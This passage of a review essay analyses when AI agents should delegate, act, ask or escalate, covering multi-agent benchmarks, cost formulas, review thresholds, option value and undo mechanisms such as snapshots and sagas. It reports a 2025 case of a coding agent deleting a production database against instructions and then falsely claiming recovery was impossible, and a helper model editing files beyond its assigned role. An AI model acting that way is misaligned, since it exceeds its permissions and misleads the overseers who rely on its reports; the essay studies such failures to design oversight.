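A second pair of models on each benchmark gave mixed results. On ViBench, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the lead and GPT-6 Luna as its worker, partial routing cut the cost per application from $0.82 to $0.30, but the score fell from 93.4 to 88.2. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 15 tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as its worker and 14 without it. Arya and Jain ran these pairs only once. They also did not compare the judge's scores with human scores, or check whether the lead delegated the subtasks named in its instructions.

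*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) achieved large savings without scoring the worker on each subtask. It gave GPT-6.1 Sol a short instruction to hand searches, test runs and similar legwork to a small model on the user's own hardware, and to do the main coding itself. Sol solved 29 of 50 long programming tasks with or without the helper, but delegation cut its own cost from 2.11 to 0.70 dollars per task. It also answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly either way, and delegation reduced the cost to 41% of what it was without the helper. The saving depends on having enough legwork to hand over. Among coding tasks that Sol could finish alone in fewer than 25 model calls, 11% cost more with delegation.

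Gu and Lin also tried a helper small enough to fit on a laptop. Working alone, it solved none of 30 programming tasks. As Sol's helper it did no harm, and the pair solved 30 of 50 tasks, but only 22 without the instruction about what to delegate. A model's results on whole jobs are therefore a poor guide to how useful it is on narrow ones. Partial routing reduces this problem by scoring each subtask separately, but the scores still come from solo runs, where a weak model writes its backend code from its own bad plan.

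### When adding agents helps

Most evidence on speed, cost and accuracy comes from comparing one agent with several. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working alone and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The other three used an orchestrator, a debate among equals, or a mixture of the two. Teams and single agents had matched computing budgets.

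| Work | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The average effect over all of these was close to zero. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. It spent much of its budget on messages.

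Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but the exact threshold is uncertain because it is a ratio of two regression coefficients, and one of them, the direct effect of adding agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression predicts only about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations held out of the fit. The models tested are from 2025, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each.

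Their best-known finding is that agents working separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. It still makes sense that an orchestrator that checks the parts before combining them lets fewer mistakes through.

The comparison also depends on how many tokens each side may use. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team equal thinking budgets on questions whose answers combine several facts. The single agent did as well or better, unless something degraded its use of its context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the mathematical case for single agents assumes their accuracy doesn't fall as their context fills up. Over a long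 job it may well fall. A sub-agent with a short brief avoids that problem but loses information in the hand-off. Arya and Jain suspect that fresh contexts explain much of their gain on ViBench.

Delegation can make work faster or slower. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of small agents answered a query in 7.9 seconds, while one agent of the same size took 21.8 seconds, partly because each of the team's calls had a much shorter prompt. But a lead agent can lose a lot of time waiting for its worker. The median Terminal-Bench task took 14 minutes for Sol alone and 69 minutes with partial routing at δ = 0.75. In Gu and Lin's long programming tasks, the median rose from 25 to 38 minutes.

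Extra agents raise costs when they add work without replacing expensive work. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports that using several agents doubled the cost of an answer, from 0.95 to 1.93 cents, and made it 31% slower. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as teams grew, so smaller teams were still cheaper.

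Models are not reliable judges of when to delegate. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that 77 of 166 workplace tasks did not need sub-agents. When they let eight models delegate, costs generally rose. Most of the open-source models became faster and more successful, but the closed-source ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, became slower and less successful. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 created sub-agents in 89% of its runs on accounting tasks, about five per task. It found no matching gain in performance, and so attributes such heavy delegation to the models' preferences.

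How the agent divides the work can matter more than whether it delegates. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents had to build a server that would earn as much as possible from running a model. GPT-6.1 Sol gave each of its 18 sub-agents one component or setting to improve. They produced patches to the reference design, but the job needed a new design, and the server earned little.

### When the fastest bid wins

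A delegator can't act on measured quality if it accepts the first offer it receives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents bought meals and building work from businesses' agents. The customers' agents were told to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

The agents mostly took the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, the first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never did. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only about 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. The selection rates don't show how much worse the chosen offers were, but they do mean that a business in such a market would gain more from answering faster than from doing better work.

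When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value that customers got fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The market was artificial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Still, a delegator can take the simple precaution of setting a deadline for bids, as in Smith's Contract Net, and comparing them only after it has passed. For high-stakes purchases, Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping a person involved.

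### What the score leaves out

A major strength of this approach is that its claims can be tested. A company can see which subtasks its agent will hand over, disagree with a particular score, and run the comparison again. Readers can see the problems with partial routing described above only because Arya and Jain published their formula, their costs and the results at each setting. Nobody could check an unweighted list of task characteristics this way.

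But the formula has no term for the expected loss from an error that nobody can repair, so a drop in quality counts the same whether or not the error can be undone. In the illustrative case, D was 0.2625 for matching customer records at δ = 0.5. The costs and quality scores could be the same whether the worker only flags suspected duplicates or deletes them without a backup, so the policy would be to delegate both. Counting the worst drop doesn't fix this, because a drop can never exceed 1, whether the failure is an ugly web page or the loss of a database.

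In the ViBench profile at δ = 0.40, writing backend logic scores about 0.10, which leaves the decision to the lead, while setting up the database scores about 0.17, so the lead delegates it. Database setup includes migration scripts, which change a database's structure. ViBench's database is new and empty, so a bad script wastes a few minutes, but the same script could destroy customer data on a company's live database.

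Defenders of the engineering view can reply that much delegated work is drafting, analysis and code, which someone can check before it takes effect. This is a good reply for these experiments, where the agents worked in isolated containers and a failed attempt affected nobody. Gu and Lin also designed their system so that the strong model reads everything the helper reports before using it. For such work, an error that the strong model catches wastes only time and tokens, so a score based on cost and quality seems about right.

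The reply holds only if the check is good and comes before any harm is done. In Gu and Lin's tests, the laptop-sized helper edited source files in 9 of 50 runs, although its job was legwork. Such edits are harmless in a container with tests still to come, but a helper with access to a live system could do damage before anyone read its report. In partial routing, the lead delegates verification too at δ = 0.75, even though the worker's verification scored 4.4 out of 10 and the lead's scored 6.4. The lead is still prompted to verify what comes back, which leaves it with two conflicting instructions.

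A company can override the score by hand. Arya and Jain note that the policy is plain text, and suggest that a team might keep sensitive work such as authentication with the lead whatever the savings. The support agent's owner could do the same for deletions without a tested backup. But the lead can also delete the wrong record, even though it is the stronger model.

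## The view that irreversible loss should be priced into the same decision

Partial routing's score leaves out the loss from irreversible errors, but a delegator could include it by multiplying the estimated cost of such an error by its probability and subtracting the result. On the decision-theoretic view, irreversibility needs nothing beyond this kind of arithmetic. When nobody can undo an action, a mistake costs more, and finding out beforehand whether the action is a mistake is worth more. A delegator can express both effects in dollars and weigh them against speed, cost and accuracy. An agent should still take more care over a deletion than over a draft because more is at stake, just as it should take more care over 1,000 dollars than over ten.

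### When software should act and when it should ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then either did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

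Horvitz's principle is that software should act only when acting has a higher expected utility than doing nothing, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the user. Let H be the harm of acting when the user doesn't want the action, and B the benefit of acting when the user does, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is better when the probability that the user wants the action exceeds

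p* = H ÷ (H + B).

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the agent should act only when the chance that the user wants the action is above 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. An irreversible action does more harm when it is unwanted, so its threshold is higher without any special rule. Horvitz describes other factors that change the threshold through the same calculation. A user who is concentrating on another task loses more from an interruption, which raises the threshold, and a user in a hurry loses more from missing help, which lowers it.

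The software can also ask the user first. Asking is usually a little worse than going straight ahead with an action the user wants, and much better than going ahead with one the user doesn't want. This gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The software does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

Recent work applies this reasoning to language-model agents. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an agent weigh the expected gain from a clarifying question against the effort it costs the user. On four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions were costly. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold for an agent that can hand its decision to a human. The agent should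 act only if its confidence is at least

1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error).

If asking a human costs $5 of their time and an error costs $1,000, the agent has to be at least 99.5% sure it is right before acting alone. This calculation treats escalation as a fixed cost, which leaves out the chance that the human makes the same mistake.

### When a review pays for itself

A delegator can allow for imperfect reviewers with one more number. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability p, a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, an uncaught error loses L, and the review costs k. The review pays when

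p × c × L > k.

*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) derives the same condition for agents that can request a critique of their next step. It states this as a minimum chance of error, equal to the cost of the critique divided by the product of its reliability and the average gain from a correction.

Suppose the support agent picks the wrong record 2% of the time, and a clerk who charges $5 per review catches 80% of the errors. Each review prevents 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 errors on average, so it is worth paying for if an error costs more than $5 ÷ 0.016 = $312.50.

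If the company has no backup, a wrong deletion might cost it 1,000 dollars. The review then saves 16 dollars on average and is worth buying. With a backup, someone can restore the record for 20 dollars, but only if they notice the mistake while the backup still exists. If they notice with probability n, the expected loss from an error is

n × 20 + (1 − n) × 1,000.

| Situation | Expected loss per error | Average saving from a review | Decision |
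|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 1,000 dollars | 16.00 dollars | Review |
| Backup, 95% of errors noticed | 69 dollars | 1.10 dollars | Act |
| Backup, 60% of errors noticed | 412 dollars | 6.59 dollars | Review |

The company has the same backup in both of the lower rows, and restoring from it costs the same. But the backup only helps if the company notices a wrong deletion in time to restore the data. If it notices fewer than about 70% of wrong deletions in time, it should review deletions in advance, as it would without a backup.

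*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 case in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An owner who relied on that report would have treated a repairable loss as permanent.

Under this rule, the delegator also doesn't have to review trivial actions just because they are irreversible. If the worst fault an email could have is a misspelt greeting, and the company would pay a dollar to avoid that, a review saves 1.6 cents, so the agent can send all 200 emails without asking. If the email might instead show one customer another customer's account, L is far larger and a review may be worthwhile, even though neither email can be recalled.

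### What waiting is worth

A delegator can also wait and learn more. Economists worked out the value of waiting while studying natural environments that development would permanently destroy. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed this idea, now known as option value or quasi-option value.

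Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out with a tract of land. The owner can develop the land now or preserve it and decide again later, and development is permanent. Before the later decision, the owner learns which use of the land is worth more. An owner who has preserved the land can then choose the better use, while one who has developed it can't. The option value is

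E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E means the expected value of the later benefits. This is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, minus the best average result of choosing before. It is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always do at least as well as someone who doesn't. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, had simply replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected value, which removes the option value from the calculation.

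The support agent might face the same choice over a batch of old records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no customer needs them. Deleting them gains the company $100 if no customer needs them and loses it $100 if one does.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now, with no undo | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | 20 dollars |
| Pay 10 dollars to find out first, and delete only if nobody needs them | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 | 50 dollars |
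| Delete now, with a full undo for 10 dollars | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 | 56 dollars |

If the deletion can't be undone, the company should find out first, because doing so is worth $50 and deleting now is worth only $20. Being able to undo the deletion raises the value of deleting now to $56, so the company should then delete now, even though the chance of a mistake is the same. The option value is 60 − 20 = 40 dollars, the most the company should pay to learn the answer before an irreversible deletion.

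The same figures also give Horvitz's thresholds. Without an undo, the agent should ask whenever the probability that nobody needs the records is between 10% and 90%, and delete without asking only above 90%. With the undo, deleting is better than asking at any probability above zero, and better than leaving the records alone above about 9%, so the threshold for deleting falls from 90% to about 9%. This assumes that the company notices every mistake. If it notices only a share n of them, deleting now is worth 20 + 36n dollars, which is more than finding out first is worth only if n is above five-sixths.

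Waiting is worth something only if the delegator will learn something. The OECD's account of cost–benefit analysis makes this a condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody will find out whether customers need the records, delaying the deletion only adds to the storage bill. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when companies should adopt AI, adds that a sequence of decisions doesn't always give the decision maker an option. That requires a credible right to choose later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real choice to make when the time comes. If a company's agent will delete the records at midnight whatever the clerk reports, waiting for the report doesn't give the company an option.

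A delegator might also delete ten records, see whether anyone complains, and then decide about the rest. The classic result covers all-or-nothing choices, and economists have disagreed about whether it extends to choices of degree like this one. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, define the irreversibility effect as the tendency of someone who expects to learn more to make a first choice at least as close to the most flexible option as they would otherwise. They argue that earlier work overstated the exceptions, and that the two genuine ones they discuss are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect fails in one situation, when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. None of this makes a small trial a bad idea. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* treats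 a trial as a way to get information that waiting alone wouldn't provide.

*Metis AI* (2026) objects that the expected-value optimisation behind most AI systems will systematically underweight option value, because it treats a decision as a one-shot calculation. That is true of an agent that compares only deleting the records, worth 20 dollars, with leaving them alone, worth nothing. But the agent's mistake is to leave out the option of finding out first, which has an ordinary expected value of 50 dollars, compared with 20 for deleting the records immediately.

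The objection still matters in practice, because someone has to work out what each choice leads to several steps later. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller to do this. From a saved checkpoint, it runs the agent forward once for each available move, such as acting, gathering evidence, asking or escalating, and records whether the task succeeded, the interaction cost and whether a critical error followed. The trained controller then picks the move with the highest predicted utility. Because the training runs each move from the same checkpoint, the controller can learn about irreversible errors only in an environment that can be reset.

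### Three models that adjust control to risk

Three papers from 2026 propose fuller models of how much an agent should do without a human. None has a variable for reversibility, although the last one described here, the delegation envelope, comes close.

In Sun's Safe Bilevel Delegation, the safety constraint mostly works as a cap on the degree of delegation. The degree is 1 when a sub-agent acts without review. Sun counts a degree above 0.70 as unsafe for an intensive-care patient with a high severity score, above 0.80 for a share portfolio in a volatile market, and above 0.60 for a student who has just got three answers wrong in a row. The caps depend on how risky the situation is, but not on whether anyone could undo the decision.

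Intermediate degrees, which Sun defines as blends of the sub-agent's action and a baseline action, are also hard to apply to irreversible steps. A portfolio can be set partway between two proposals, but deleting 70% of a customer's record is not a useful compromise between deleting it and keeping it.

Sun proves that putting more weight on safety never makes the resulting policy less safe, but the proof assumes that more weight never increases the safety loss, which is nearly the same claim. Sun also divides accountability along a chain of agents and claims that the shares add up to 1, but they add up to the amount the delegator passed to the first agent. If the delegator passes on 0.7 and the first agent passes on half of that, each agent gets 0.35. The missing 0.3 presumably belongs to the delegator, whom the formula leaves out. Sun does say in advance which results would count against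 the framework, such as a version with fixed weights scoring within 1% of the full one.

Yan and colleagues ask when a human should take over from an AI, and when to hand the work back, if mistakes come in clusters. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test edits the wrong file, and the misleading result makes its next diagnosis worse. They model the rate of incidents at time t as a Hawkes process,

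rate(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is a baseline rate, the tᵢ are the times of past incidents, and φ is the extra risk from each, which fades with time.

They have some evidence that this happens. They labelled errors in 163 coding sessions and tested their predictions on 78 held-out sessions, which contained 52 incidents. A model with a memory of recent incidents predicted the timing of new ones better than a model without it. It also did better on a benchmark with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. They call these analyses exploratory because the labels are provisional and they had already explored different versions of the model before settling on the larger test.

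They then simulated a project with either a human or an AI in charge. The human costs more to employ but can check the AI's work, so that errors trigger fewer further errors. Their method learned when to switch between the two, and they scored the results as project quality minus the costs of labour, risk and handovers.

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
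| Benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned switching | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without the timing of past incidents | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human throughout | – | −96.0 |

Switching beat leaving either party in charge throughout. Without information about when past incidents occurred, however, the policy that started with the human did worse than never handing over. The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time if the tendency of errors to trigger others was half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal. Raising the human's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

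Yan and colleagues model risk, but nothing in their simulated world is irreversible. Project quality drifts back towards the level that current work supports, so the effect of any loss fades. The severity of an incident doesn't depend on checking, and the supervisor sees each incident immediately. The controller sets the probability of a switch in the next moment but can't order an immediate one. Yan and colleagues recognise that a critical incident may need an immediate override, but they leave this out of the model. Their policy suits a project that is slowly going wrong better than one at risk of a permanent deletion, because a takeover after the deletion can save only the records that remain.

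The delegation envelope sets the limits in advance. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define it as the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if the agent has understood the task, used admissible evidence, followed a permitted procedure and has the authority to act. An agent can't always be certain of these four conditions, so they require

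P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. In their example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may place a hold on a new fare and draft a notice to the traveller, but it must not buy the ticket without approval.

In many of their examples, what an agent may do depends on whether the action can be reversed. An agent may isolate a compromised computer but not delete its data, and change a branch of the code but not deploy it. They also propose measuring how often an agent's reversible actions can be rolled back within a stated time. But R measures severity, and they don't say how to compute it or how quickly α should rise. The paper is conceptual and reports no data, and both authors are executives at a company that develops such systems.

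The decision-theoretic view can supply the missing threshold. If asking costs 5 dollars, the formula in *Act or Escalate?* gives an α of 99.5% for the deletion without a backup, where an error costs 1,000 dollars. For the deletion with a backup and good monitoring, where the expected loss is 69 dollars, it gives 92.8%. Reversibility then affects the envelope by changing the size of the loss. Like Hsu and colleagues, Armesto and Kolb want limits on whole sequences of steps, for example to stop one person from both drafting and approving a payment.

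### When the estimates are wrong

All of this depends on numbers that a delegator rarely has, such as the exact rate at which its agent deletes the wrong record. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem by proving that an error in a probability does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. Its example is Mozilla's system for testing code changes, where a failed test may or may not mean that the change broke something. Estimating the probability of a real fault at 0.3 when it is 0.5 doesn't affect the agent's decision, but estimating it at 0.8 when it is 0.7 makes the agent withdraw a change that it should have escalated.

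In the deletion example, the 5-dollar review is worth its cost if the chance of error is above 0.625% without a backup, or above about 9% with a backup and good monitoring. With any estimate between those thresholds, the company would review the irreversible deletion and let the reversible one go ahead, so its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing either decision.

Not knowing an agent's error rate is more of a problem when the potential loss is very large. If a wrong deletion would cost a million dollars, a review is worth its cost unless the chance of error is below one in 160,000. The company would need about 480,000 deletions without an error to be 95% confident that its agent was that reliable. It will never have that record, so it should review. If the agent errs 2% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, a reviewed deletion still has a 0.4% chance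 of losing a million dollars. That is an expected loss of 4,000 dollars, so the company shouldn't delete anything unless the deletion is worth more than that.

Overconfidence is especially damaging if the agent estimates its own chance of error. *Act or Escalate?* shows that the expected cost rises with the size of any systematic bias in that estimate. For example, an agent that puts its chance of error at 0.5% when it is 2% would skip the review of an irreversible deletion, saving $5 but losing $16 on average.

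Another objection is that averages are the wrong guide to rare disasters. Suppose a company worth a million dollars can save 100 dollars through a deletion that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing it 900,000 dollars. On average the company gains about 10 dollars, but its owners might reasonably refuse. Decision theorists can reply by measuring utility instead of money, as Horvitz does. If the owners' utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a common way to represent dislike of risk, they should refuse unless the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 23,000. If they considered only expected money, they could accept any chance below about 1 in 9,000. Using utility accounts for the owners' attitude to risk, but they still need to know the probability of disaster, and in practice nobody could distinguish 1 in 9,000 from 1 in 23,000 by watching the agent work.

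Errors can also be correlated. If the agent deletes 500 records and errs independently 2% of the time, about ten deletions will be wrong, and a much worse result is very unlikely. But the 2% might instead be the chance that a faulty matching rule makes all 500 wrong. The average is still ten, but in the worst case every record is lost, at a cost of 500,000 dollars.

Applying the review rule to each record separately would then waste money. The company would spend 2,500 dollars on 500 reviews, even though checking one record would be just as likely to reveal the fault. That check costs five dollars and saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 500,000 = 8,000 dollars on average. If the company suspects a common fault, it should review a few records before the agent deletes any, and then let the agent delete in small batches.

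The reviewer may also tend to make the same mistakes as the agent. A second agent built on the same model might catch 80% of errors in general but only 20% of the first agent's errors. The saving from a review would then fall from 16 dollars to 4, which is less than the review costs. A delegator therefore needs to measure how often each reviewer, human or AI, catches the errors the agent actually makes.

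### A hard limit or a price

Doubts about the estimates are the main reason to prefer a hard constraint, such as "never delete a record without a tested backup". An overconfident agent can set p too low and skip a review, but it can't bypass a database that refuses the command. A constraint is also easier to audit, because checking whether a backup existed takes a minute, while checking the agent's estimates means reconstructing what it believed at the time.

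Pricing the loss also raises a moral problem, because the company sets the price, but part of the loss falls on customers whose records disappear and who never agreed to the figure. Under Haklidir's rule, a robot must get fresh consent for irreversible actions, so even if it is very confident that the resident won't miss something, it still needs permission to throw it away.

The decision theorist replies that a constraint implies a price, even if nobody has stated it. Horvitz let LookOut's users set its thresholds directly, and noted that such thresholds imply an assumed model of expected utility. Suppose the company decides that, on average, no more than 1% of its 500 deletions may be wrong. At an error rate of 2% it expects ten wrong deletions, so reviews have to prevent five. Each review prevents 0.016 on average, so the company needs about 313 reviews, which cost roughly $1,560. Under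 this limit, the company pays $312.50 for each wrong deletion it avoids.

The company may never have considered that figure, but it can now check whether it is sensible. The limit wastes money if a lost record costs 50 dollars and is too loose if one costs 1,000 dollars, because the remaining 187 reviews would then also be worth their cost. A complete ban on deletions implies that no benefit could justify the risk, but few companies believe that about deleting a stale duplicate.

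This reply is right about what a constraint implies, but the agent doesn't necessarily have to work out the price case by case. Suppose the company lets its agent skip the review whenever it is sure it has the right record, and it is wrong in 1% of those cases. Each skipped review saves 5 dollars but loses an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 dollars, so a flat rule to review every irreversible deletion would be cheaper. Someone who thinks entirely in prices should therefore accept some hard constraints, because they cost less than an agent's bad estimates. The moral argument is harder to answer in terms of prices, because putting a higher price on the customers' losses is not the same as asking them.

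A delegator can also combine a price on the loss with a cap on its probability. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes such a rule for agents that act on information they stored earlier. The agent may act only if the expected loss is below a fixed limit and no greater than the cost of not acting, and the probability of a loss above that limit is low enough. Suppose the limit and the cost of not acting are both 30 dollars, and the highest acceptable probability is 1%. A deletion with a 2% chance of losing 1,000 dollars has an expected loss of 20 dollars, so it passes the expected-loss test but fails the probability test. For this deletion, the 1% cap has the same effect as pricing the loss at 3,000 dollars, because a 1% chance of losing 3,000 dollars is an expected loss of 30 dollars.

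The two tests protect against different mistakes. The cap still works if someone has badly underestimated the loss, as long as they recognise that it exceeds 30 dollars. The price test still works if the loss is so large that even a 1% chance is far too high. But both use the agent's own estimate of the probability, so an overconfident agent could pass both tests and delete a record that a flat ban would have saved.

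## The view that agents should be built to undo their actions

The decision-theoretic view treats the ability to undo an action as fixed. In the example of the old records, being able to undo the deletion made it better to delete them immediately than to find out first whether anybody needed them. Some engineers conclude that a company should spend less effort deciding when its agent must pause and more building ways to undo its actions. Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how people design the agent's tools. An agent can do more without asking if its tools keep old versions, delay changes or provide a way to cancel each action.

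### Four ways to make a step recoverable

A snapshot saves the current state before the agent changes it. Copying everything is slow when an agent makes dozens of tool calls, but newer systems save only what has changed. *Planarian* (2026) describes one that takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace after every call. On nine system-administration tasks, it added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full snapshots. Most of these tasks used few files, so the system might add more time to a job that rewrites a large database.

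Staging keeps a change provisional until a person or program has checked it. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction, holds back their effects, then commits or discards the whole group. Discarding took a median of 4.17 milliseconds in 15 trials. On 45 risky workflows, rejecting the risky transactions cut the average task time from 25.55 to 23.64 seconds, but only because the rejected tasks stopped early.

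Delayed sending applies the same idea to messages. An email that waits half an hour in an outbox is easy to withdraw, because no customer has seen it. If none of these methods works, the company can prepare a compensating step, such as an adjustment to the next bill after a wrong refund.

The support agent's tools might change as follows. The times are illustrative.

| Step | Without recovery | With recovery | When the undo ends |
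|---|---|---|---|
| Delete records | Erase them at once | Hide them, and erase them after 30 days | After 30 days |
| Refund 50 dollars | Pay at once | Queue the payment until 5 p.m. | At 5 p.m., after which the company can only compensate |
| Send the email | Send at once | Hold it for 30 minutes | When it leaves the outbox |

Keeping each action reversible takes time or storage, and a customer who has asked the company to erase their data may also object to the 30 days. But it lets the agent finish its part of the job immediately and a person review the results while they are still easy to change. This works only if someone checks before the undo expires, because by the earlier arithmetic, an undo helps little when most errors go unnoticed.

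### From databases to agents

Database engineers dealt with this problem long before language-model agents existed. A database transaction either completes all its steps or has no effect, but a long transaction can hold up others who need the same data. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual solution to Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, who proposed sagas in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with a compensating operation. If a trip-booking program reserves a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

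*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists two other precedents, both from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. A learned reset policy keeps the program out of states that it can't reliably leave. A relative-reachability penalty applies when the program's actions cut off states it could otherwise have reached. Destroying the only copy of a file would incur the penalty, because the program could no longer reach any state in which the file exists. However, learning to reset takes practice, which a company wouldn't want an agent to do on its payment system.

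Sagas are hard to write for agents because nobody knows beforehand which steps an agent will take. Perera and colleagues therefore build the rollback from a log of the agent's tool calls. When a call fails, their software retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If both fail, it goes back through the log and compensates the completed calls. This requires a list of which tool compensates which, such as cancelling a flight for booking one, and where to find the compensating tool's inputs, such as the confirmation number. They report that on complex problems this was at least 1.5 times better in both speed and token use than having a language model handle the recovery.

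The software assumes that a tool with no known partner has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it is most dangerous when an action can't be undone. A tool that sends emails may have no partner because nobody can recall an email, so a rollback would skip 200 sent emails just as it would skip 200 file reads. It would be safer to treat a tool with no known partner as irreversible until someone shows otherwise.

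### When the user changes the job halfway

Sagas deal with steps that fail, but an agent's step can also succeed and then become unwanted because the user has changed the request. In *Revisable by Design* (April 2026), Zhai, Li and Wang study agents that accept such changes while they work. They argue that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its actions are, however well it plans.

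They separate the agent's beliefs from the state of the world. The beliefs are the text the agent has accumulated, such as instructions, notes and observations, and software can always roll them back by cutting off the end of the text. The world can be rolled back only in part. An agent can forget that it sent an email, but the customer still has it. (Rolling back only the beliefs can do harm of its own, since an agent that has forgotten a refund may pay it again.)

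Zhai and colleagues put every action into one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | It doesn't change the world | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible (R) | Another action exactly undoes it | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable (K) | No exact undo exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, booking a ticket |
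| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Settling a payment, deleting unique data without a backup |

"Idempotent" is a confusing name for the first class. The word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether an agent performs it once or many times, which includes actions that change the world, such as setting a flag.

The reversibility ratio of a task T is

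ρ(T) = (number of tools in classes I and R) ÷ (number of tools available for T).

Suppose the support agent has five tools, which let it search the records, draft an email, delete a record with a backup, pay a refund and send an email. The first three are in classes I and R, so ρ is 0.6. Without the backup, ρ falls to 0.4. A company can therefore raise ρ, making a task more reversible, without changing the task's goal.

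But the ratio counts tools, regardless of how often the agent uses them or how much damage they can do. Adding a calculator would raise it from 0.6 to 0.67, but the agent still couldn't recall an email it had sent. Zhai and colleagues also claim that an agent taking n steps should expect at least (1 − ρ) × n steps that carry an unavoidable cost. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. With ρ at 0.6, an agent that makes 99 searches and sends one email has one such step, but the formula gives at least 40.

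When the user changes the request, their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request. It undoes or compensates for everything from that step onwards, as far as it can, and replans the rest. They prove that this has the lowest cost, but the proof only compares it with rolling back everything from a different step. Suppose the agent has paid 120 refunds when the company says that the third customer shouldn't get one. The method would reverse 118 refunds and then pay 117 of them again, although only the third needs to be reversed.

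Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event or arranging a trip. The main runs used DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. A second language model scored how well the result fitted the revised request.

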